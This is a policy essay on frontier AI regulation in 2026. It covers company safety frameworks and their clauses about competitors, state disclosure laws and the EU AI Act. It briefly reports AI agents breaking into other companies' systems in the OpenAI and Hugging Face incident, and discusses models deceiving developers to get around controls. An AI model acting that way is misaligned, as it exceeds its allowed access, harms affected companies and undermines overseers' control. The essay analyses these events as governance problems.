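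If many took Bengio's advice, the companies would lose some of the people most likely to object from inside. But a public resignation can put pressure on a company from outside. The writer Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes a campaign focused on getting individual companies and researchers to stop. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that quitting while raising the alarm obviously works. The dates fit this view, since Amodei published his first call to slow down on 12 September, within days of Coxon's resignation. However, Amodei gave other reasons, and Hubinger's warning had drawn attention too.

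Critics on the other side think even Amodei's slowdown goes too far. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sees two ways to win: create the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, or reach superintelligence first. In his view, the plan threatens both. It assumes that an owner can withdraw a dangerous model, which rules out open weights. China already leads in open-weight models, and Leavy reports that the Chinese model Qwen was downloaded three billion times in six months.

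Leavy is probably right that strict release rules would hurt American open-weight developers, but it is less clear that a slowdown would help China catch up at the frontier. *America First*, an essay on pacing and open models, speculates that a slowdown would probably hold back open models elsewhere too, presumably because followers would have less to distil. American companies might also keep their lead by slowing public releases more than internal progress, but that would do little about the dangers of using the models internally.

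Bauschard agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never defines what it means to lead. Amodei warns that a Chinese lead could let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that building drones also takes factories, minerals, energy and engineers, so a somewhat better model would not be enough. He also argues that a very large American lead could be dangerous, citing a 2025 FP Analytics report that warned China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI.

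The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* treats the use of AI across the economy as the contest that matters, and suggests that China may already be years ahead in it. Public distrust holds back adoption in Western countries, so the Center recommends rigorous safety evaluation and transparent governance. If the Center is right, good rules would strengthen America's position.

### Why a company should set the pace

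Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but asks why his company should have so much say in its own regulation. Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic, since the government would make competitors adopt testing and audits that Anthropic already has. He also expects the company to revise its proposals when they get in its way.

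Karpf doubts that voluntary evaluators would be much of a check. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept those supervisors because the government requires it. Karpf argues that if evaluators at Anthropic earn a fifth as much as the staff around them, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal.

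Amodei asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, and his November essay is about legislation, so it is unfair to say he wants only self-regulation. A rule can benefit Anthropic and still be good. But the leaked draft supports Karpf's suspicion, because in it Anthropic turned its ideas into legal text and made it hard for the government to overrule a developer. Anthropic's voluntary measures are even less secure, since the company can drop them as it dropped its earlier promises to stop.

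## Company safety frameworks and their clauses about competitors

In 2026, Anthropic dropped the promises to slow or stop from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The companies write these documents themselves, although California, New York and Illinois now require large developers to publish one. All three companies have written down what they may do if a competitor is less careful.

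### From threshold to decision

For chemical and biological weapons, for example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest version took effect in July, starts with a threshold. A model crosses it if it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic results.

Staff then assess whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic used to choose its tests in advance, but in October 2024 it began to require an argument that the model was far enough below the threshold, backed by the best tests available at the time. This approach can catch new dangers that tests chosen in advance might miss, but it leaves more to the company's judgement.

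A model that crosses the threshold needs safeguards. Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous requests and answers, with exemptions for trusted users. It also pays outsiders to look for ways around the filters and protects the model's weights from theft. Anthropic aims to make a strong argument that the model, whether used or stolen, will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

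A higher threshold covers models that could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon of this kind. At that threshold, safeguards should also hold against well-funded groups. Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry but does not promise to meet it alone.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the dangers that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision.

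OpenAI uses two main thresholds, High and Critical. It promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and Critical requires safeguards during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time in *Path to Astra* in September 2026. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

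These safeguards can be expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the sections on safeguards don't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A company with such loose requirements could weaken its safeguards without formally changing its requirements.

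Google DeepMind's 2025 framework follows much the same sequence. The company sets thresholds called critical capability levels, tests for early signs that a model is approaching one, and has internal councils approve the response.

### How the promises became conditional

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and it repeated the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Under the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind its models.

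Even the 2023 version of Anthropic's promise allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. In a footnote in place by 2025, the company went further and said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic also relaxed some details of its framework. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because staff on the shorter schedule had put frequent testing ahead of good testing. It also admitted finishing one round of assessments three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed the range of attackers its security had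 to stop, excluding all sophisticated insiders.

OpenAI wrote its own clause about competitors in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It set four conditions. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, and it would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

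The condition about overall risk gets easier to meet as a rival behaves worse, because once the rival has released a model that helps people make weapons, a second such model may add little risk. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is a real limit, but its level depends on the rival's safeguards. The clause may also change, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

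Google DeepMind took a similar but less detailed position in February 2025. It wrote that some safeguards are worth much less to society unless every relevant developer adopts them, so its own adoption might depend on what others did.

By early 2026 Anthropic was also finding its thresholds hard to apply. On 10 February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it rewrote its whole safety policy and removed the commitment to pause. One executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

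The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also contains three commitments that depend on competitors, two of which concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress.

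| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon. | It will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. | It will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can. |
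| Strong evidence shows that one competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost. | It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay. |

Anthropic makes no specific promise for a close race against a careless competitor, the case most likely to tempt a company to cut corners. Close races are normal. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic does not define how many months make a significant lead, so it could decide that its lead was too small for its promise for a significant lead to apply.

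A July 2026 revision settled one doubtful case in Anthropic's favour. The company would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace stayed constant because other sources of progress had slowed. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the point where progress starts to accelerate sharply. But this means a company could hand over much of its research to AI before the commitments on highly capable models applied.

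Anthropic remains free to do more than it has promised. It used the six-week delay in November mainly to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

### An example with two companies

An example with invented numbers shows when a clause about competitors helps. Two equally capable companies, A and B, each decide whether to keep or drop their safeguards. Each has business worth 50, and safeguards cost 10. A company that drops its safeguards while the other keeps them can release models earlier, and so takes 10 from its rival. Each company without safeguards also creates risks of accidents, lawsuits and public anger, which cost A and B 15 each on average.

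| | B keeps its safeguards | B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its safeguards | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A gets 15, B gets 45 |
| A drops them | A gets 45, B gets 15 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

A gains 5 by dropping its safeguards whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore drop their safeguards and each get 20, although each would have got 40 if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

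The result can change if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each has a clause under which it keeps its safeguards until it sees the other drop them, and then drops its own for good. A company that drops its safeguards first gains 5 in each round until its rival notices, then loses 20 in each later round. Over ten rounds, it comes out ahead only if the rival takes more than eight rounds to notice. So both companies keep their safeguards if each can see what the other is doing and expects the competition to continue.

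Companies are likely to drop their safeguards if these are hard for rivals to observe, or if one company expects to win the whole race soon and so does not fear retaliation. The arrangement could also end if a company wrongly believes that a rival has cheated and drops its own safeguards in response. OpenAI has promised to confirm that the risks have changed before dropping its safeguards, but this helps prevent such a mistake only to the extent that OpenAI can find out what other companies are doing.

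The clause fails if B never intends to keep safeguards. A then gets 15 by keeping its own and 20 by dropping them, so it drops them. A third company with the same clause would see two rivals without safeguards and drop its own too. The least careful company can therefore set the level of safety for everyone, even if all the others would have preferred to stay careful.

A government could change the result by fining any company that drops its safeguards 6. A would then do better by keeping its safeguards whatever B did, getting 40 instead of 39 if B kept its own and 15 instead of 14 if B dropped them. But if B were in a country without the fine, it could drop its safeguards and get 45 while A got 15. Opponents of regulation fear this outcome with China. How much a real company would lose depends on how long its safeguards delay a release, and even short delays can be expensive. Hyperdimensional's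 *What Should Be Done* points out that developers earn back much of a frontier model's cost in its first few months of broad availability.

### Whether one careful company lowers the risk

Anthropic defends its policy change with Amodei's argument that if careful companies stop, careless ones will determine how AI is developed. It calls this a collective action problem, in which nobody can get a good result by acting alone, because society faces the total risk from all developers. Anthropic admitted that the situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

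The strength of this defence depends on the danger. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can choose the least guarded model that is good enough, so one company's filters achieve little once an equally capable model is available without them. Loss of control is different, because each company's models are a separate source of accidents. Suppose two companies without safeguards each had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster would be 19 per cent, falling to 10 per cent if one company made its models safe. Acting alone would nearly halve the risk, unless the careful company fell so far behind that it could no longer influence the other. Anthropic's commitments about competitors do not distinguish between these two dangers.

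If the company goes ahead with a risky model partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it requires itself to explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also report what it did to encourage regulation. Outsiders can use these disclosures to criticise the decision, but they cannot overrule it.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. They asked why another company should make a promise if even Anthropic could not keep its own. This is a serious problem in the example above, because a company will hold back for a rival only if it believes the rival's promise.

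Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, object that AI companies define, carry out and enforce their own safety rules while under pressure to release models. They compare this to the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, which crashed twice after Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety certification for the American aviation regulator. Such a system can fail without anyone acting in bad faith, because each relaxation that causes no disaster makes the next one easier to justify.

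Anthropic's policy partly fits this pattern, because it went through several small changes before the large one in 2026. But Anthropic publishes a list of changes with each version, so outsiders can see what it has dropped. This makes a gradual decline in standards easier to notice, though not necessarily easier to stop.

*What Should Be Done*, written by a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, still treats company frameworks as the best starting point for public standards, because the leading developers currently know most about how to write them. It calls for independent auditors to check whether companies follow their frameworks, and concedes that at first these auditors would mostly be holding companies to their own rules. Such an auditor would have to pass a company that had lowered its safeguards under its own clause about competitors. To prevent this, a public standard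 would need a minimum that no company could lower in response to a rival.

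## California, New York and Illinois: laws that require disclosure

California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have set minimum safety requirements, but the governor vetoed it. The three state laws that followed mostly require the largest developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them, and none lets the state stop a model's release.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

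State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, along with some expensive modified versions. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and be able to shut a model down completely. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, the attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

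In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares SB 1047 with later rules and counts the shutdown clause among the bill's most controversial parts. The bill would also have placed duties on auditors and required companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers. European lawmakers never seriously considered either a shutdown power or duties for computing providers.

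Opponents said the bill would drive research away, and OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that it would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. A move to Texas would also not have reduced America's research lead. A more serious worry for the country was that the duties and fines might slow developers wherever they worked. Because of the veto, neither claim was tested.

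Governor Gavin Newsom gave a different reason when he vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. Although that is an argument for a broader law, the next bill, SB 53, was narrower. Wiener based it on the report of an expert group that Newsom had convened. An analysis for the California State Assembly described it as "very light-touch".

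### Three laws from one template

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as good for both safety and industry. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of SB 53. The details below come from the texts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

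All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. The main duties apply to "large" frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that passes the compute threshold must still publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors, secures its model weights and responds to incidents. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The summary can appear on the day of release, so the laws add no waiting period. Companies may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details.

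The laws also cover models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers in California can choose a different reasonable schedule, but in New York the state must agree to it.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
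| Main duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
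| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Compulsory every year |

New York and Illinois also require large developers to register and help pay for administering the law. To register, a company mainly supplies the names of its owners and contacts. Unlike a licence, registration does not require the company to show that its models are safe.

California and New York both weakened their bills before they took effect. One version of SB 53, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required yearly independent audits from 2030. The final law only requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) says lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill.

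New York's bill originally required outside evaluations and would have barred developers from releasing models that posed too high a risk. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. They then replaced much of its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The maximum fines fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

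Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first state law to require an audit. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and its pay cannot depend on the result. It can see the unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. According to the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets after Anthropic and others raised concerns. They also postponed the start by a year.

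### What these laws share with other frameworks

CSIS compared nine frameworks: these three laws, SB 1047, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, the European Union's code of practice, the commitments companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a legislative proposal from Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce risks. All but Anthropic's proposal require security measures, such as protecting model weights from theft. Most also protect whistleblowers, although New York removed those protections from its bill.

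The frameworks differ much more in which risks they cover. American bills generally cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most now also cover loss of control. Under the three state laws, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The European code also covers harms such as large-scale manipulation.

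CSIS thinks the rules became similar because the same companies, academics and campaigners helped shape most of them. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that the shared rules are sufficient. CSIS calls them the minimum that the parties would accept, and notes that the stricter state proposals failed while those close to existing company practice became law.

Because the laws are similar, a developer can use much the same framework in all three states, which reduces the cost of complying with them. Opponents still often complain of a "patchwork" of state rules, and Levi and colleagues, who advise companies, also use the word. The laws differ most in their deadlines and audits. On incident reporting, the states can accept equivalent federal rules in place of their own.

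### Why compute thresholds go out of date

A compute threshold is easy to apply in advance, but it becomes a worse guide to danger over time. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and a dangerous capability takes 4 × 10^26 today. If better algorithms halve that amount every year, after two years a developer could build the capability without passing the threshold. Meanwhile, developers train the best models with more and more compute, so the threshold also starts to cover models that are no longer near the frontier.

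Distillation makes the problem worse because it can produce small, powerful models. An early version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million to make, but New York eventually dropped the clause. CSIS points out that other techniques might produce such models too. DeepSeek-R1 fell far short of the general threshold.

Outsiders also find it hard to check which developers the laws cover. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10^26 operations as of May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. None was Anthropic's, yet the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic among the companies the Illinois law covers. Developers often keep their training figures secret, so such estimates can easily miss models.

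California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether outsiders could verify them. But the legislature would have to pass any change, which is slow in a field where leading companies release several models a year.

Hyperdimensional, written by a former White House adviser, proposes regulating companies rather than individual models, partly because training is getting cheaper. It also argues that companies make many models and that the most important risks may come from how companies use them internally. Future models might also keep learning after release, so their weights could change daily or differ for each user, making it unworkable to require fresh approval for every changed model.

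The state laws already partly regulate companies rather than models, through their revenue threshold and their reports on internal use. But revenue is a crude measure too. A laboratory could raise billions from investors, train a frontier model and avoid the main duties because it had not sold anything yet. Regulating companies would also do little about Newsom's worry if a small firm built a dangerous specialised model. A regulator with the power to add a company to the list could deal with both cases, though companies would find it harder to predict whether the law applied to them.

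### The first year

Of the three states' laws, only California's SB 53 had its main duties in force in 2026. The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident soon exposed a gap in SB 53, which did not cover it, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Wiener called the omission a mistake.

Under the definition of a critical safety incident, an agent can break into another company's systems without triggering the duty to report. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their faster deadlines would not close this gap.

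The state could still investigate. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His department was also monitoring whether the wider industry complied with California law. The public can't easily judge compliance because incident reports are confidential and California's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027.

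State law did not cause the best-known delays of 2026. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, attributes the June limits on Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models to the Trump administration. Anthropic itself chose to delay training that November. State law also gives a developer little reason to move its laboratory. The RAISE Act, for example, applies to models that operate in New York, wherever the company trained them.

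The evidence covers only one year of one law, but that law probably reduced America's research lead very little. SB 53 notes that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. The main new burdens are paperwork, legal risk and, from 2028, the Illinois audit. None of these requires a company to stop training or delay a release.

### Companies write the rules they must follow

The low cost is tied to the main criticism of these laws, which is that a company writes its own framework and the state can fine it for breaking its own rules but not for writing weak ones. ARI complains that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and it requires a company that makes such a change only to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

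The Illinois audit has the same limitation, since the auditor checks a company against the law and the company's own framework. CSIS cites a rating by SaferAI, a group that assesses companies' risk management, in which the best company scored 34 per cent. If that rating is roughly right, the laws mostly enforce weak standards.

These laws may discourage companies from making strong safety promises. A company that promises a specific test or level of security can be fined for failing to deliver it, while a vague promise is much harder to break. The fines alone are too small to matter much, since $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of any large developer's annual revenue. But a finding that a company broke its own safety rules could damage its reputation and help people suing it.

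Disclosure still has some value. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects safety staff who report serious dangers. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in applying the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state. What regulators learn could help them write firmer standards later, though Congress could override the state laws first.

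California may also bring back the audits it dropped. In December 2026, state lawmakers proposed placing independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Auditors with ongoing access could catch violations that a yearly review would miss.

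## The European Union and Britain: making rules from behind the frontier

The European Union and Britain are both tests of the idea that only a leader in AI can set the rules for it. Europe has no company at the frontier, yet the EU has gone further than any American state in regulating frontier models. CSIS finds that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm. Britain is also behind and has no frontier law, but American companies let its government test their models before release.

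### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act became law in August 2024 and mainly regulates how people use AI. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications or marks exams (European Commission, *AI Act*). A separate part covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Their developers must document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

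Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California. Developers must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, when they know that a model will pass the threshold, but may argue that it does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also extend these duties to a model below the threshold, such as DeepSeek-R1, without a new law.

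Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also report serious incidents, keep the models secure, and assess and reduce the risks. These include the risks covered by the American state laws, as well as manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

The Act sets out these duties in a few lines. The detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote in a little over nine months and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter works roughly as follows:

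1. The developer writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk and says which are acceptable.
2. It tests each model for the main risks. It must normally bring in independent evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.
3. It goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.
4. It sends the Commission a report on the model, normally by the day of release.
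5. It watches for problems afterwards and reports serious incidents. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

As in the American state laws, the developer writes its own framework. But the duty to reduce risk comes from the Act itself, so the Commission can decide that a company followed its framework and still did too little.

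### Who signed the Code

The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters of *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Signing gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called the rest of the Code, on transparency and copyright, "overreach", according to TechInformed. No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories, TechInformed also found. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they comply.

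xAI accepted the safety chapter but rejected the others, so at least one company found the rules on catastrophic risk easier to accept than those on copyright.

### What the Commission can enforce

For the first year, developers had to comply but the Commission could not punish them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, examine models and order companies to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe or order the model withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

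The European Commission prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' break-ins that summer, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November it asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. By late November it had not publicly gone beyond asking questions.

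It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. One article exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this might exclude the incidents. Another article requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. If the exemption applies, Europe's law has a gap much like California's, and the most capable models could fall outside it for as long as companies only use them internally.

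The Commission also has few people to check what companies tell it. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warn that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results for itself.

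### How far a market can replace a lead

Europe's power over American developers comes from its roughly 450 million consumers. Companies often follow a large market's strict rules everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect.

European rules on frontier models have more effect outside Europe when they require testing than when they block a model. If a developer tests whether a model can help someone make a weapon, the result holds in every country, so a European duty to test can make the model safer worldwide. But if the Commission took a model off the European market, Europeans would lose access while the company went on selling it in America and using it internally.

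The Code also draws on what the best developers already did, and the companies helped write it. Europe could therefore make safety practices compulsory without a research lead, but it depended heavily on the leading companies to know which practices to require.

### Why the technical standards came late

Europe has had more trouble with the rules for high-risk uses, which depend on harmonised standards. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but companies need to know how to measure accuracy and how much is enough. The Commission therefore asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write detailed specifications. National standards organisations comment on each draft and normally vote on the final text.

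The Commission then checks whether the standard reflects the law and, if it does, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Listing creates what the Commission's *General FAQ* calls a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators presume that a company meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may ignore the standard, but then it has to show in some other way that it complies with the law.

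The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but they weren't ready. Smith, who writes about AI standards, blames the delay on the need for agreement within one of the largest and most varied European standards committees in memory. The committee also had to cover subjects that had no established practice. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to skip the final vote on a delayed standard if the earlier consultation went well. Some comments would then have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

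One standard, on how companies should manage quality, passed in July 2026 and took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. By then the EU had already postponed the duties the standards were supposed to explain. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason, along with the slow creation of national authorities and inspection systems, and says these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

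The position in December 2026 is as follows:

| Part of the AI Act | When it applies |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026; models already on sale by August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| High-risk systems sold on their own | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk systems built into products | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

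Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the postponement did not affect the duties for general-purpose models. The Act lets developers of those models rely on the Code until a harmonised standard exists, so the Code serves as a provisional standard, as the Asilomar statement did.

This delay matters for anyone who prefers standards to a pause. Three and a half years after the Commission's request, most of the high-risk rules still do not apply. A country that waited for full consensus before regulating frontier models could use up any plausible research lead before it had a standard. A small group of experts can work much faster, as the drafting of the Code showed, but the Code has had less scrutiny and fewer people have agreed to it.

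### What data protection law did to investment and new products

Critics often say that European regulation has already made Europe fall behind in technology. The Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (2025), for example, says Europe's risk-averse model has set it back, but gives no data. The AI Act is too new for good estimates of its effect, but economists have studied an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has limited how companies collect and use personal data since May 2018.

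In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jia, Jin and Wagman compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. The number of deals per week in the EU fell by 17.6 per cent relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 per cent. The comparison assumes that investment in both places would have moved in the same way without the law. It also covers only the first few months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators behaved.

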